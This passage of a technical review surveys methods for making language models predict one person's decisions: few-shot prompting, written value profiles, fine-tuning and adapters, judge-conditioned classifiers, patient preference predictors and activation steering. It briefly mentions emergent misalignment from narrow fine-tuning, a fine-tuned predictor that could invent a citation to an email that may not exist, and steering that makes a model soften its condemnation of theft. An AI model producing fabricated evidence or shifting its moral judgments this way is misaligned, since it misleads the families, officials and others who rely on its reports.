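| Four models without examples, average | 45.2% | 49.6% |
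| All 64 combinations, average | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Each annotator's most frequent label | 49.9% | 46.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The method did not on average reliably beat the majority baseline, which always predicts each annotator's most frequent label. On harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.7 points below that baseline without examples, so its 9.9-point gain put it 8.2 points above. That looks like a real improvement, but He and colleagues did not test that comparison. They also picked the combination after seeing how all 64 did on the same test cases, which inflates the best result. After correction for multiple comparisons, only three of the 64 gains over the unconditioned model remained significant on harmlessness, and none on helpfulness.

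The even split of the examples probably explains part of the poor results, because it doesn't show the model how often each annotator is neutral. The majority baseline uses that kind of information. A builder could state the person's label rates in the prompt, though He and colleagues did not try this.

Their other evidence that the examples capture individuals is mixed. When an annotator disagreed with the majority of raters, the system gave that annotator's label 36.7% of the time on one task and 36.0% on the other. Always predicting the consensus would score zero on these cases, and picking one of the three labels at random would score 33.3%. A better sign is that when the system departed from the consensus on these cases, it chose the annotator's label over the remaining one 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It did worst with people who were often neutral or often disagreed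 with others. This is discouraging, because people with unusual judgments have the most to gain from a model of their own.

### Predicting which kidney a patient would accept

*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea in medicine. Each of 605 patients made six choices, each between two donor kidneys that differed in how long the patient would wait, how long the organ would work normally and how long it would work poorly. GPT-4 had to predict one of each patient's choices from some of the others.

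| Earlier choices shown | Correct predictions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 72.0–78.8% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 74.7–81.3% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 76.7–83.0% |

Cheng and colleagues used synthetic patients. They drew personal weights for each one from a statistical model fitted to real patients' answers, then generated the patient's choices from those weights. GPT-4 therefore had to recover a formula with three inputs, and real patients may not follow one. They also report no score for GPT-4 without earlier choices, or for always picking the kidney that most patients would prefer. Without those scores, we can't tell how much of the 80% comes from using the patient's earlier choices.

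*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives another reason for caution. When deciding who should receive a donated kidney, language models had starkly different priorities from people's and rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin.

It is also unclear whether such a task needs a language model. Ellis and Huang found that a standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to each person's first 13 lottery choices, predicted 75% of their new choices, about the same as Claude.

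When a case consists of a few numbers, a language model may add nothing to an ordinary formula. But a grant application is many pages of prose, which a formula can't take as input. This suggests using the language model to turn the prose into numbers, then using a formula to decide.

### Scoring with the model, deciding with a rule

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called few-shot comparative regression. The profile is a list of target values between 0 and 1, one for each named attribute. For every attribute, the model reads a definition, five scored examples similar to the new case, and all the options side by side. It writes a short reason and then a score for each option. A rule outside the model picks the option whose scores are closest to the targets.

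Suppose the foundation can fund one of two projects, and the officer's profile has two attributes, a safe result at 0.7 and benefit to the town at 0.8. The model scores project A at (0.8, 0.3) and project B at (0.4, 0.9). The distances from her target are

- A: √((0.8 − 0.7)² + (0.3 − 0.8)²) = √0.26 ≈ 0.51
- B: √((0.4 − 0.7)² + (0.9 − 0.8)²) = √0.10 ≈ 0.32

Project B is closer to the officer's target, so the rule picks it. The model never chooses between the projects, so its own preferences have less influence on the result. If the officer changes her target, she can rerun the rule on the stored scores.

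Under this rule, a third project scoring (1.0, 1.0) would be 0.36 from the target and would lose to B, although it is safer and does the town more good. Measuring distance from a target makes sense when she wants a certain amount of an attribute, such as risk, but makes little sense when more is always better. Adams and colleagues note that other rules could replace the distance rule, including ones that weight the attributes.

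They tested the method on 336 moral questions with six attributes and on 500 pairs of chatbot replies with five attributes. They counted an answer as correct if the chosen option was the nearest to the target according to human labels.

| Test | Model | Target described in the prompt | Scores and distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
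| Chatbot replies | Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

A coin toss would score 50% on the chatbot replies, so only the last result is a large improvement. The examples in this method also teach the model how to use the scale. They are not the target person's decisions, and the targets were artificial lists of numbers. When Adams and colleagues instead showed two small models five similar cases, each with the right choice for the target, and asked them to choose directly, accuracy either barely changed or fell. This counts against the simplest form of the advocates' case, at least for small models.

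Past decisions could supply the weights that the distance rule lacks. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 models compare pairs of replies on 87 attributes, then fitted a formula to known verdicts:

*P*(A preferred) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇)

Here *dᵢ* records which reply has more of attribute *i*, *wᵢ* is the weight of that attribute, *b* is a constant and σ converts the total into a probability. Fitting the weights raised average agreement with the verdicts on unseen pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. In tests on three datasets the gains flattened after 128 to 256 verdicts, about as many as the officer has on file. But the verdicts came from public datasets, and one person's verdicts may be harder to fit.

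One small result suggests that the model should learn how much weight the person gives each attribute. On 21 cases selected because models disagreed about them, seven human raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but on only 57.6% of overall verdicts. If that holds more widely, the officer and her colleague see much the same strengths and weaknesses in an application but weigh them differently.

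### Turning decisions into a written profile

Examples take up space in the prompt, and people can't easily work out someone's standards from 200 of them. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads a rater's past ratings and writes a description of the values behind them. A second model, trained on other raters, predicts new ratings from the description.

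To measure what the description loses, the researchers compared prediction errors. They took the average loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the rater's actual answer, and calculated

share kept = (loss with no information − loss with description) / (loss with no information − loss with examples)

If the three losses were 1.00, 0.92 and 0.90, the description would have kept 0.08 of the 0.10 reduction in loss, or 80%. On the four large datasets, descriptions written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the reduction. The raw examples always held the most information. Demographic facts generally held less than the descriptions, except on a survey of political opinions.

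How much a description helps depends on how well it is written. Descriptions by two smaller models did not help significantly on a dataset about offensive chatbot replies. In Ellis and Huang's lotteries, GPT-5.4 scored 71% with descriptions it had written itself and 74% with Claude's.

Much of the information a description keeps may also be about a type of person rather than the individual. On the offensive-reply data, assigning each rater one of two shared descriptions kept 60% of the information in the examples. Eight shared descriptions did about as well as a separate one for each rater. Results were similar for political opinions, but shared descriptions kept much less on hate speech and moral judgments.

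The page-long description loses information, but the officer can check it. Several sets of values can explain the same decisions, so the description may give the wrong one. If she has rejected three universities over their overhead charges, it might say that she distrusts academics. She would notice that at once and could delete it. A model shown her 200 old verdicts instead could pick up the same false pattern without her noticing.

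Deleting the line may not be enough if the builder keeps the person's past verdicts in the prompt. Ellis and Huang gave models both a person's instructions and their past choices. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

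## The case for fine-tuning the model on the person's record

A prompt often fails to override the tendencies a model acquired in training. In *Twin-2K-500*, for example, nearly all the digital twins accepted a risky vaccine that many of the real participants refused. Fine-tuning changes those tendencies directly, so a model trained on the grant officer's record should lean towards her verdicts even if its instructions never mention her.

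Advocates also argue that a model can be trained on more material than a prompt can hold. Sorensen and Choi could fit only 16 to 35 of a rater's labels into their prompts. If the officer's 200 applications average 3,000 words, a model with the whole file in its prompt would have to process 600,000 words for every new case. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, add that long prompts slow a model down and tend to lower the quality of its answers. They prefer to keep the space for material about the task.

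### Training on one person's decisions

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The trainer shows the model each old application *sᵢ* and adjusts the weights *θ* to make the officer's actual verdict *aᵢ* more probable. Formally, training minimizes

*L*(*θ*) = −Σᵢ log *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*)

A case adds 0.11 to this loss if the model gives her verdict a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 if the probability is 0.2. The cases the model gets badly wrong therefore change the weights most.

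If her file includes reasons, the trainer can make the model predict those as well as her verdicts. The loss then has one term for every token, so a 100-word note contributes over a hundred terms and the verdict contributes one. Most of the training therefore teaches the model how she writes. A trainer who cares more about her decisions can give the verdict extra weight.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, learns from pairs of outputs instead. For each case the trainer supplies an output that the person prefers, *y*⁺, and one that she rejects, *y*⁻. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

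−log σ( *β* [ log (*P*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*⁺ | *s*) / *P*₀(*y*⁺ | *s*)) − log (*P*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*⁻ | *s*) / *P*₀(*y*⁻ | *s*)) ] )

Here *P*₀ is the original model, σ converts a number into a probability, and *β* controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. The loss falls when the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities under *P*₀.

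The officer's file contains no such pairs, but a builder could make some by having a model draft an approval and a rejection, both with reasons, for each old application. The builder would then mark the draft that agrees with the officer's verdict. The officer could also compare drafts herself, which takes less effort than writing an assessment.

DPO is less suitable for bare verdicts. Suppose she approves 80% of a certain kind of application and the original model is undecided about them. The supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model approves with probability 0.8. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, the DPO loss is lowest at a probability above 0.999. The model would still predict her more likely verdict, but its confidence would no longer show which cases are close calls.

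### The size of an adapter

Retraining every weight is expensive and leaves the builder with a full copy of the model for each person. A LoRA adapter avoids this by leaving each large matrix of weights *W* alone and adding the product of two thin ones:

*W*′ = *W* + *sBA*

where *s* is a fixed scaling number. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they hold 65,536 weights, one for every 256 in *W*. *A* boils the 4,096 numbers coming into the layer down to eight, and *B* spreads those eight back over 4,096, so the adapter can push the output in only eight directions. *B* usually starts at zero, which means that training begins from the unaltered model.

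A builder adds such a pair to many of the model's matrices. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) tested private adapters with 4.19 million weights per person, the same number as in 64 pairs of the size above. Each adapter takes up about 8 megabytes, so storage is rarely a problem for one person.

There is too little data. Two hundred approve-or-reject verdicts contain at most 200 bits of information, and an adapter of that size has about 21,000 weights per verdict. It could memorize all the verdicts without learning any of her standards. Builders usually guard against this by holding back some decisions and stopping training when the model's agreement with her on those decisions stops rising. But with 40 held back, the standard error on a score of 64% is 7.6 points, which is too large to show when to stop.

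Mistakes are also harder to spot than in a prompt, because the officer can't check 4.19 million numbers by reading them. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's activations what its fine-tuning was about. Training on narrow material can even change behavior in unrelated areas, as in emergent misalignment.

### Private adapters, shared models and generated adapters

A builder who has records from many people doesn't have to train on each one separately. There are three main designs.

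With one adapter per person, the builder trains each adapter on that person's record alone. This works even if nobody else's data is available.

A shared model trains on everyone's decisions, and each case is labeled with the person whose decision the model should predict. It needs to learn only once what all competent officers have in common. Centaur, a model trained on many people's choices in psychology experiments, is also a shared model.

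The remaining design uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. It takes some of a person's examples and generates an adapter for that person, with no further training. To train one, Augenstein and colleagues split each training user's examples into two batches. The hypernetwork makes an adapter from one batch, and they measure how well the model predicts the other batch with that adapter attached. They then use the errors to adjust the hypernetwork. On three writing tasks, such as composing a product review in the user's manner, the generated adapters scored as well as or better than private adapters and examples in the prompt. The scores measured word overlap with the user's real text, so they are little evidence of how well the adapters reproduce a person's judgment.

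Sui and colleagues compared the designs on tasks closer to decisions, using Llama 2 7B, an old and fairly small model. The tasks were picking the tag a person would give a film, sorting news articles, and predicting the star rating that went with a person's review.

| Method | Film tags | News categories | Average rating error (stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the task, nothing about the person | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 |
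| The same, with the person's past cases in the prompt | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 |
| Generated adapter | 52.1% | 80.4% | 0.215 |
| Private adapter | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 |
| Shared components plus eight personal numbers | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 |

Private adapters, each trained on one person's record, did clearly better than putting past cases in the prompt on film tags and slightly better on ratings, but worse on news. This is some of the better evidence for fine-tuning on a person's record, though the gain from the personal data can still be small. Without any training, the model's rating predictions were off by 1.342 stars. Training on other people's ratings cut the error by 1.121 stars, and adding a private adapter cut it by another 0.040.

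The last row is Sui and colleagues' own system, which grew out of asking how much of a private adapter is specific to one user. They took 32 directions from some users' adapters and found that 54% to 68% of other users' adapters lay along them, compared with under 1% for 32 random directions. Much of what each private adapter had learned was therefore common to many users.

The system learns shared patterns once, for everyone, as a bank of 32 small adapters. It uses a person's history to select candidates from the bank and the new case to narrow them to four. Eight numbers fitted to the person then make a final correction. On film tags, the system scored 63.4% without the eight numbers, which added only about one point. Choosing the candidates at random instead of by the person's history lowered the score to 49.7%. The history was very useful, but mostly for finding which shared patterns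 the person fits.

A system that generates adapters needs records from many people doing the same job, which a small foundation won't have. It may also work badly for people unlike anyone in the training data. Augenstein and colleagues concede that a generated adapter would serve an "iconoclastic" user badly, and they expect that only real fine-tuning would help such a user much. That is a good argument for private adapters, but they don't test it.

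### Telling a shared model which judge is deciding

Courts keep large records of decisions by named judges. Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, used 13,937 decisions from UK employment tribunals. The task was to predict from the facts and claims whether the claimant won, lost, partly won or got some other outcome. They fine-tuned Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion weights, with and without the judge's identity in the prompt.

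They also built a classifier on the same model. It represents each judge as a list of numbers learned in training. For each possible outcome, a "gate" between 0 and 1 sets how much weight that list gets.

| Setup | Score with outcomes counted equally | Score with outcomes weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 49.2 | 61.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 57.2 | 72.3 |
| Fine-tuned, judge named in the prompt | 60.1 | 72.9 |
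| Classifier with learned judge vectors | 65.2 | 75.6 |

The scores are F1 out of 100, which combines how many cases of an outcome the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that outcome. Naming the judge added 2.9 points on one measure and 0.6 on the other. The larger gain depends heavily on rare outcomes, and the rarest had only 83 test cases. Each figure comes from a single training run.

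We can't attribute all of the classifier's extra five points to the judge vectors, because it differs from the prompted model in other ways. Sójka and colleagues isolated the judge's contribution on a smaller model. The gated vector scored 3.1 points higher than using no judge information, while simply attaching the vector to the text features scored 6.2 points lower, so how a builder supplies a person's identity can evidently matter as much as whether the model has it.

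To see how much each system relied on the judge, Sójka and colleagues replaced the real judge in every test case with 32 others. The classifier's predictions changed about two and a half times as much as a prompted model's. This test resembles a shuffled-person control, but it leaves out how much accuracy falls when a system is given the wrong judge, which is the crucial number.

The judge vectors may also partly reflect which cases a judge receives. The vectors of judges who mostly close cases on procedural grounds group together, apart from those of judges who mostly rule on the merits. The facts come from the final written judgments, so a judge's phrasing may give the outcome away. Some countries would not allow this kind of analysis, including France, which bans the statistical analysis of judges' identities to predict their decisions.

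### InterviewSim: adapters against examples

Famous people leave long records, so researchers can compare training and prompting on the same material. For *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) collected 23,536 interviews with 1,000 public figures, including musicians, athletes, scientists and business leaders. The interviews contain 671,424 question-and-answer pairs. They put the oldest 80% of each person's interviews in the training set and tested on the newest 20%, so a model had to predict what the person said later.

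For each of 100 of these people, the researchers trained a separate adapter for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on about 1,375 of the person's questions and answers. They compared each adapted model with the original model given 100 of the person's answers in its prompt. Other language models graded the free-text answers for similarity to the real ones, contradictions with known facts about the person, and personality. A multiple-choice test covered facts from the interviews.

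| Qwen3-8B with | Similarity (1–5) | Contradictions | Personality match | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name only | 2.67 | 14.7% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| 100 past answers in the prompt | 2.73 | 13.8% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| One adapter per person | 2.44 | 16.6% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| One adapter trained on all 1,000 people | 2.33 | 18.2% | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures how people communicate but not what they know, which fits the free answers. The private adapters came closer to the person's personality, but their answers were less like the real ones and contradicted the facts more often, even compared with a model given only the person's name.

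Multiple-choice accuracy rose to 79.0%, which would not have happened if the adapters had simply lost the facts. The adapters seem to contain facts that the model fails to use when it answers freely. Perhaps interviewees talk in specifics, so a model that copies their manner makes more claims that can be false.

Li and colleagues argue that the model is too small, and that 8 billion weights can't retain the details a prompt supplies directly, but they didn't fine-tune a larger model to check. Size does affect the starting point, since GPT-4.1, given only the person's name, scored 85.9% on the multiple-choice test, higher than any version of Qwen3-8B. A stronger model might learn someone's manner without getting more facts wrong, so the weakness the study found in small fine-tuned models may not apply to large ones.

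The study counts more strongly against the argument about capacity. GPT-4.1's prompt had room for 1,000 questions and answers, or about 99,000 words, which is most of what each adapter learned from. Increasing the number of questions and answers from 100 to 1,000 raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 87.3% to 89.3%. A record of that size fits in a prompt, so capacity is no longer a reason to train the model on it. The officer's 600,000 words might still be too long, but a one-page summary of each application would fit.

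The test also measures memory more than judgment. Of its questions, 61% cover life stories and careers, and 28% cover motivations and values.

### Training on what a person reads

The officer has issued few verdicts compared with the amount of text she has written and read, so a builder may want to train on the text instead. Two German studies tried something similar with general knowledge.

For *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026), Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues collected the Google search histories of 316 adults and downloaded the pages they had visited. The participants answered 36 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a small model retrieved relevant passages from a participant's downloaded pages and predicted the participant's answer.

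The model matched 31% of the participants' answers, compared with 25% by chance. But the participants got 64% of the questions right, so a program that always gave the correct answer would have matched them 64% of the time. The model also did worse than this baseline at predicting whether a person would get a question right. Its predictions were correct 54% of the time, compared with 64% for assuming that everyone always knows the answer.

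*From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, trained the model on the pages instead of putting them in the prompt. The team trained one adapter for each of 150 people, on a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Each adapter made the model better at predicting unseen pages from its own person's history. When the team tested the adapters on other people's pages, 72% of that improvement remained, so the other 28% was specific to the person.

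However, the adapters did not bring the model's answers closer to the person's. After a correction for its preference for common phrases, the model matched 33.7% of answers without the adapters and 32.9% with them. Where a person had answered wrongly, the adapter made the model less likely to make the same mistake, because it had made the model a little better informed.

People forget much of what they read, and both models were tiny, so these numbers don't carry over to grant decisions. But a builder who trains a model on the officer's emails could make the same mistake. The model will get steadily better at predicting her prose, and the builder may take this as a sign that it is getting better at predicting her verdicts.

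### A predictor for patients who cannot decide

The best-known proposal to fine-tune a model on someone's writings comes from medical ethics. When patients cannot decide for themselves, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, and relatives often guess wrong. Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested predicting the answer from surveys of people with similar demographics. Critics replied that this treats patients as members of a group and ignores their own reasons.

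*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and earlier treatment decisions. The relatives and doctors would still decide, with the model's prediction as one more piece of evidence.

Earp and colleagues have not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of their proposal, according to their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They point instead to a Swiss system that Starke and colleagues describe in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). It predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, which is at least as good as typical estimates for relatives. But that system applied machine learning to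 survey answers from 1,811 people, so its success doesn't show that a model can learn treatment preferences from somebody's emails.

Earp and colleagues also cite the 85% figure from the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' work, and suggest that a predictor with "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most relatives. They note that the figure is normalised. It came from putting interviews in the prompt, without fine-tuning.

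In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin doubts that predicting text is a way to predict preferences. Sharadin points out that climate models also make predictions, but nobody expects them to predict medical choices. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change a language model's answer, and fine-tuning can change which wordings work. Earp and colleagues accept that wording is a problem and propose to test prompts systematically. On the larger question of whether the models can predict preferences, they quote another ethicist's advice: "let's build them and find out". That is reasonable, and the test is fairly simple. Healthy volunteers can say what they would want in described situations, and researchers can compare their answers with predictions from the model and from the volunteers' relatives.

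In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) raise a related worry that a fine-tuned model could still fall back on the views most common in its original training data, even when the patient held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues answer that the trainer controls how strongly the new data influences the model, for instance by training on it more times. But the patient's writings may not mention ventilators or feeding tubes, and repeating the training won't add that information.

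Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the patient's writings show what they would want, the family should read the passage itself. Otherwise, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population, while its answer appears to be the patient's own. Fine-tuning also discards context, because a remark counts the same whether it was serious or a joke, and whether the patient wrote it last month or twenty years ago. Marchegiani proposes that an AI system search the patient's writings and show the family the relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources.

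The dilemma leaves out the cases in between, where a person's writings contain many weak clues that settle nothing individually but together make one choice more likely. For example, Park and colleagues' interviews contained clues to far more survey answers than the interviewees stated outright. The grant officer's file likewise contains no verdict on a new application but plenty of evidence of what the officer would decide. A trainer can also keep some of the context by including the date and recipient of each message in the training text.

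Marchegiani's alternative, a search system, has a clear advantage when the family wants reasons, because it would show them what the patient actually wrote. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that explains itself by citing an email from June 1990, in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive after a stroke like the one his friend's father had. A fine-tuned model would generate that citation from its weights, so the email might not exist. InterviewSim's adapters contradicted the facts more often than the untrained model did.

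Other objections concern privacy, the patient's relatives and cost. Private emails are sensitive, and social media posts often show a version of the person meant for others. Earp and colleagues propose asking for consent in advance, letting people exclude sources and running the model on local computers. Relatives who disagree with the prediction may feel that they now have to prove their case. Earp and colleagues reply that families could choose not to use the model, unless the patient was known to want it. Some critics would rather spend the money on getting more people to write down their wishes, but decades of campaigns to do this have had limited success.

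Sharadin objects on moral grounds that a system rewarded only for accuracy has an incentive to make people's preferences easier to predict. A model trained on a finished record can't influence that record. But the risk becomes real if people consult the predictor while they are still well. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion for one such use, in which the predictor drafts a person's advance instructions for them to edit.

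People also disagree about what such a model should predict. Earp and colleagues think it should sometimes depart from the choice a patient would actually make. If a patient refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles, for example, they think the model should follow the patient's deeper values instead. Fine-tuning on past decisions works against this, because the loss falls only when the model reproduces the refusals. Someone building a model of the officer faces a similar choice. Training can average out her random inconsistencies, but if she has always been harder on applicants who write clumsily, the model will learn to be harder on them too, even if she would disapprove of the habit.

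## The case for steering the model's internal activations

An adapter's weights mix together everything it learned in training, so changing one trait usually requires training again. Activation steering doesn't change the model's weights, and the builder can strengthen, weaken or remove the added vector from one use to the next.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's possible behaviors to a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes where the model starts, and steering deflects its path. The paper recommends steering for changes that are temporary or depend on context. If the grant officer becomes warier after a bad year, the builder could raise the strength of a "caution" vector from 0.5 to 0.7 and lower it again later. With a prompt, the builder could only ask the model to be "slightly more cautious" and would have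 to test how much difference those words make.

Steering can also save space in the prompt, because a vector is the same size whether it summarizes ten of her answers or a thousand.

These are arguments about convenience. There is much less evidence that a vector can carry one person's judgment.

### Adding a vector

Steering changes the activations *h* at a chosen layer to *h* + *αv*. The usual way to find *v* is to collect two sets of texts that differ in the trait of interest, such as cautious and bold assessments of the same applications. The builder runs both sets through the model, records the activations at that layer and subtracts one average from the other:

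*v* = mean(*h* for cautious texts) − mean(*h* for bold texts)

Anything the two sets have in common, such as the subject matter, cancels out.

Suppose a layer had only two activations instead of several thousand. Three cautious texts produce (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), which average (4, 2). Three bold texts produce (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 1). A new application produces *h* = (2, 1), and the rest of the model turns the first activation into a probability of rejection, σ(*h*₁ − 3).

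| Strength *α* | Steered activations | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 8% |
| 0 | (2, 1) | 27% |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 1.5) | 62% |
| 1 | (5, 2) | 88% |

A strength of zero turns steering off, and a negative strength makes the model bolder. Steering also changes the second number, because the cautious and bold texts differed in that number too, perhaps because the cautious ones were longer. This changes whatever the later layers do with that number, along with the model's caution.

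In this example, steering changes every application's score by the same amount, 3*α*. It makes the model stricter but never changes which of two applications it likes better. A real model is more flexible because its later layers combine the vector with the details of the case. For a small push, the change in the output is roughly

*J*(*h*) · *αv*

where *J*(*h*) measures how sensitive the output is to each activation. This sensitivity depends on the case, so the same vector can sink a doubtful application and barely affect a safe one. Steering needs this flexibility if it is to reproduce the officer's judgment and not just her approval rate.

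Steering assumes that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann and colleagues argue that this only has to be approximately true for steering to work. Steering has worked for many simple traits, such as sentiment and formality, but one person's way of judging grants may not correspond to any single direction.

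### Choosing a layer and a strength

Builders mostly find the layer and the strength by trial. As a rule of thumb, *Fints* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing the layers 40% to 60% of the way through the model and keeping the earliest one that gives the best results on held-back cases without making the text less fluent. It then recommends testing strengths from 0.05 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05. For a model with 32 layers, that means seven layers and 16 strengths. If the builder scores all 23 settings on 40 of the officer's decisions, the best score will be partly due to luck.

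*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which fits the rule. But Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, found that the best layer depended on the task. Their most effective vector worked best at layer 39 of 42 for changing a model's choices between gambles, and at layer 8 for changing its ratings of risk.

Steering strengths are not comparable between studies, because their effect depends on the length of the vector and the size of the model's activations. Zhu and colleagues scaled their vectors to length one and used strengths of up to 900. A later system, VISTA, also uses vectors of length one, with a strength of 1.

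Steering requires reading a model's activations to calculate *v* and changing them midway through the computation to apply it. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model unless its owner offers steering as a service. Otherwise, they need a model with published weights and a computer that can run it. The studies below used open models with 2 to 14 billion weights.

### Making a model more or less willing to take risks

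Zhu and colleagues tried to change the risk preferences of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion weights. They made the steering vector in three ways:

- **From words.** They averaged the model's activations for about 20 words such as "danger" and "gamble", and subtracted the average for about 20 words such as "safety" and "caution".
- **From prices.** They asked the model for the most it would pay to play various gambles, each with some chance of winning $0, $50 or $100.
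- **From choices.** They had the model choose between two such gambles 3,000 times. After each choice, the chosen gamble stayed and a new random one replaced the other.

The choice method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique for sampling from an unknown distribution. Let *π*(*z*) be the attractiveness of gamble *z*. Suppose the model switches from the current gamble *z* to a new one *z*′ with probability

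*π*(*z*′) / (*π*(*z*) + *π*(*z*′))

In the long run, the share of time each gamble spends as the current one is then proportional to its attractiveness. A record of which gambles stayed therefore shows how attractive each is to the model.

Prices and choices both give every gamble a score. The researchers recorded the model's activations while it considered each gamble, then fitted a regression to predict the score from them. They used the regression's coefficients as the steering vector.

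They tested the vectors on four decisions from classic research on human choice:

| | High probability | Low probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 80% chance of $4,000, or $3,000 for certain | 5% chance of $100, or $5 for certain |
| Losses | 80% chance of losing $4,000, or a certain loss of $3,000 | 5% chance of losing $100, or a certain loss of $5 |

The vectors made from prices and choices made the model take more risks at positive strengths and fewer at negative ones, while the vector made from words had little effect. All three vectors changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 real-world acts are, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses. The vector made from choices had the largest effect in both directions.

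When the model completed sentences about the same acts, steering it towards risk led it to call stealing a cable TV connection "a slightly more minor offense", while steering it towards caution produced phrases such as "never right". The vector therefore also changed how strongly the model condemned the acts.

This is good evidence that steering can change what a model chooses as well as how it writes. It is weaker evidence about one person's judgment, because Zhu and colleagues made the vectors from word lists and the model's own preferences. The method that uses choices comes from a procedure designed for people, so the officer could in principle supply the choices herself. But making 3,000 choices between gambles would take her a long time and might reveal little about how she judges grants.

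The choice test also has weaknesses. The researchers picked the best layer using the same four decisions on which they report results. Their sample prompt lists the risky gamble as option A, and they don't mention swapping the order, so a vector added just before the output could partly be favoring the letter A. The risk ratings, which involve no letters, also changed, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In the same test, the smaller Gemma-2-2B always took the risky option, and no vector made a noticeable difference.

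A bigger problem for imitating a person is that people's caution varies with the situation. They tend to take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and to play safe when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. A single vector that pushes all four kinds of decision in the same direction will not produce this pattern in a model that lacks it. Similarly, imitating an officer who is bold with small grants and cautious with large ones takes more than one vector.

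*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) makes a separate steering vector for each of the Schwartz values, a standard psychological list that includes security and tradition. Each vector comes from pairs of responses to a dilemma, one that strongly expresses the value and one that does not. The system then adds the vectors for the values selected for a person. This turns a profile of named attributes into activations, but someone must still work out which values matter to the officer.

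### Making a vector from one person's history

A builder can avoid naming traits by calculating the vector from the person's own record. One common method compares the person's real texts with neutral ones that the model writes for the same prompts:

*v* = average of [*h*(real text) − *h*(neutral text)]

If someone's film reviews are unusually enthusiastic, the difference will contain enthusiasm. It may also contain boilerplate and the kinds of film the person tends to review.

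Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to remove the irrelevant parts first. For each token in a text, they calculate how much more probable it becomes when the model has read the person's other texts:

Δ = log *P*(token | the person's other texts) − log *P*(token | no history)

One method keeps the tokens with high scores, has a language model turn them into a short description of the person, and uses that description when calculating the steering vector. This generally improved the match with people's real film reviews and Reddit posts. All the measures concern writing, so they don't directly test judgment. In a version that adjusts the scores of possible next tokens instead of the activations, quality peaked at a fairly low strength and declined as the strength increased.

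The same kind of comparison works badly for verdicts, because the resulting vector would contain little more than the officer's approval rate. Suppose the builder subtracts the activations for the opposite verdict from those for the officer's real verdict, and the difference between "approve" and "reject" is always roughly *d*. Each approval then contributes *d* and each rejection −*d*. If she approves 60% of cases, the average is 0.6*d* − 0.4*d* = 0.2*d*, which pushes the model slightly towards approving everything.

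Fints, the system that Du and colleagues built, avoids a single average by making a different vector for each new request. It works as follows:

1. For each past request, the model reads the request once with related items from the person's history and once with items from other people's histories.
2. The system subtracts the second set of activations from the first and stores the difference.
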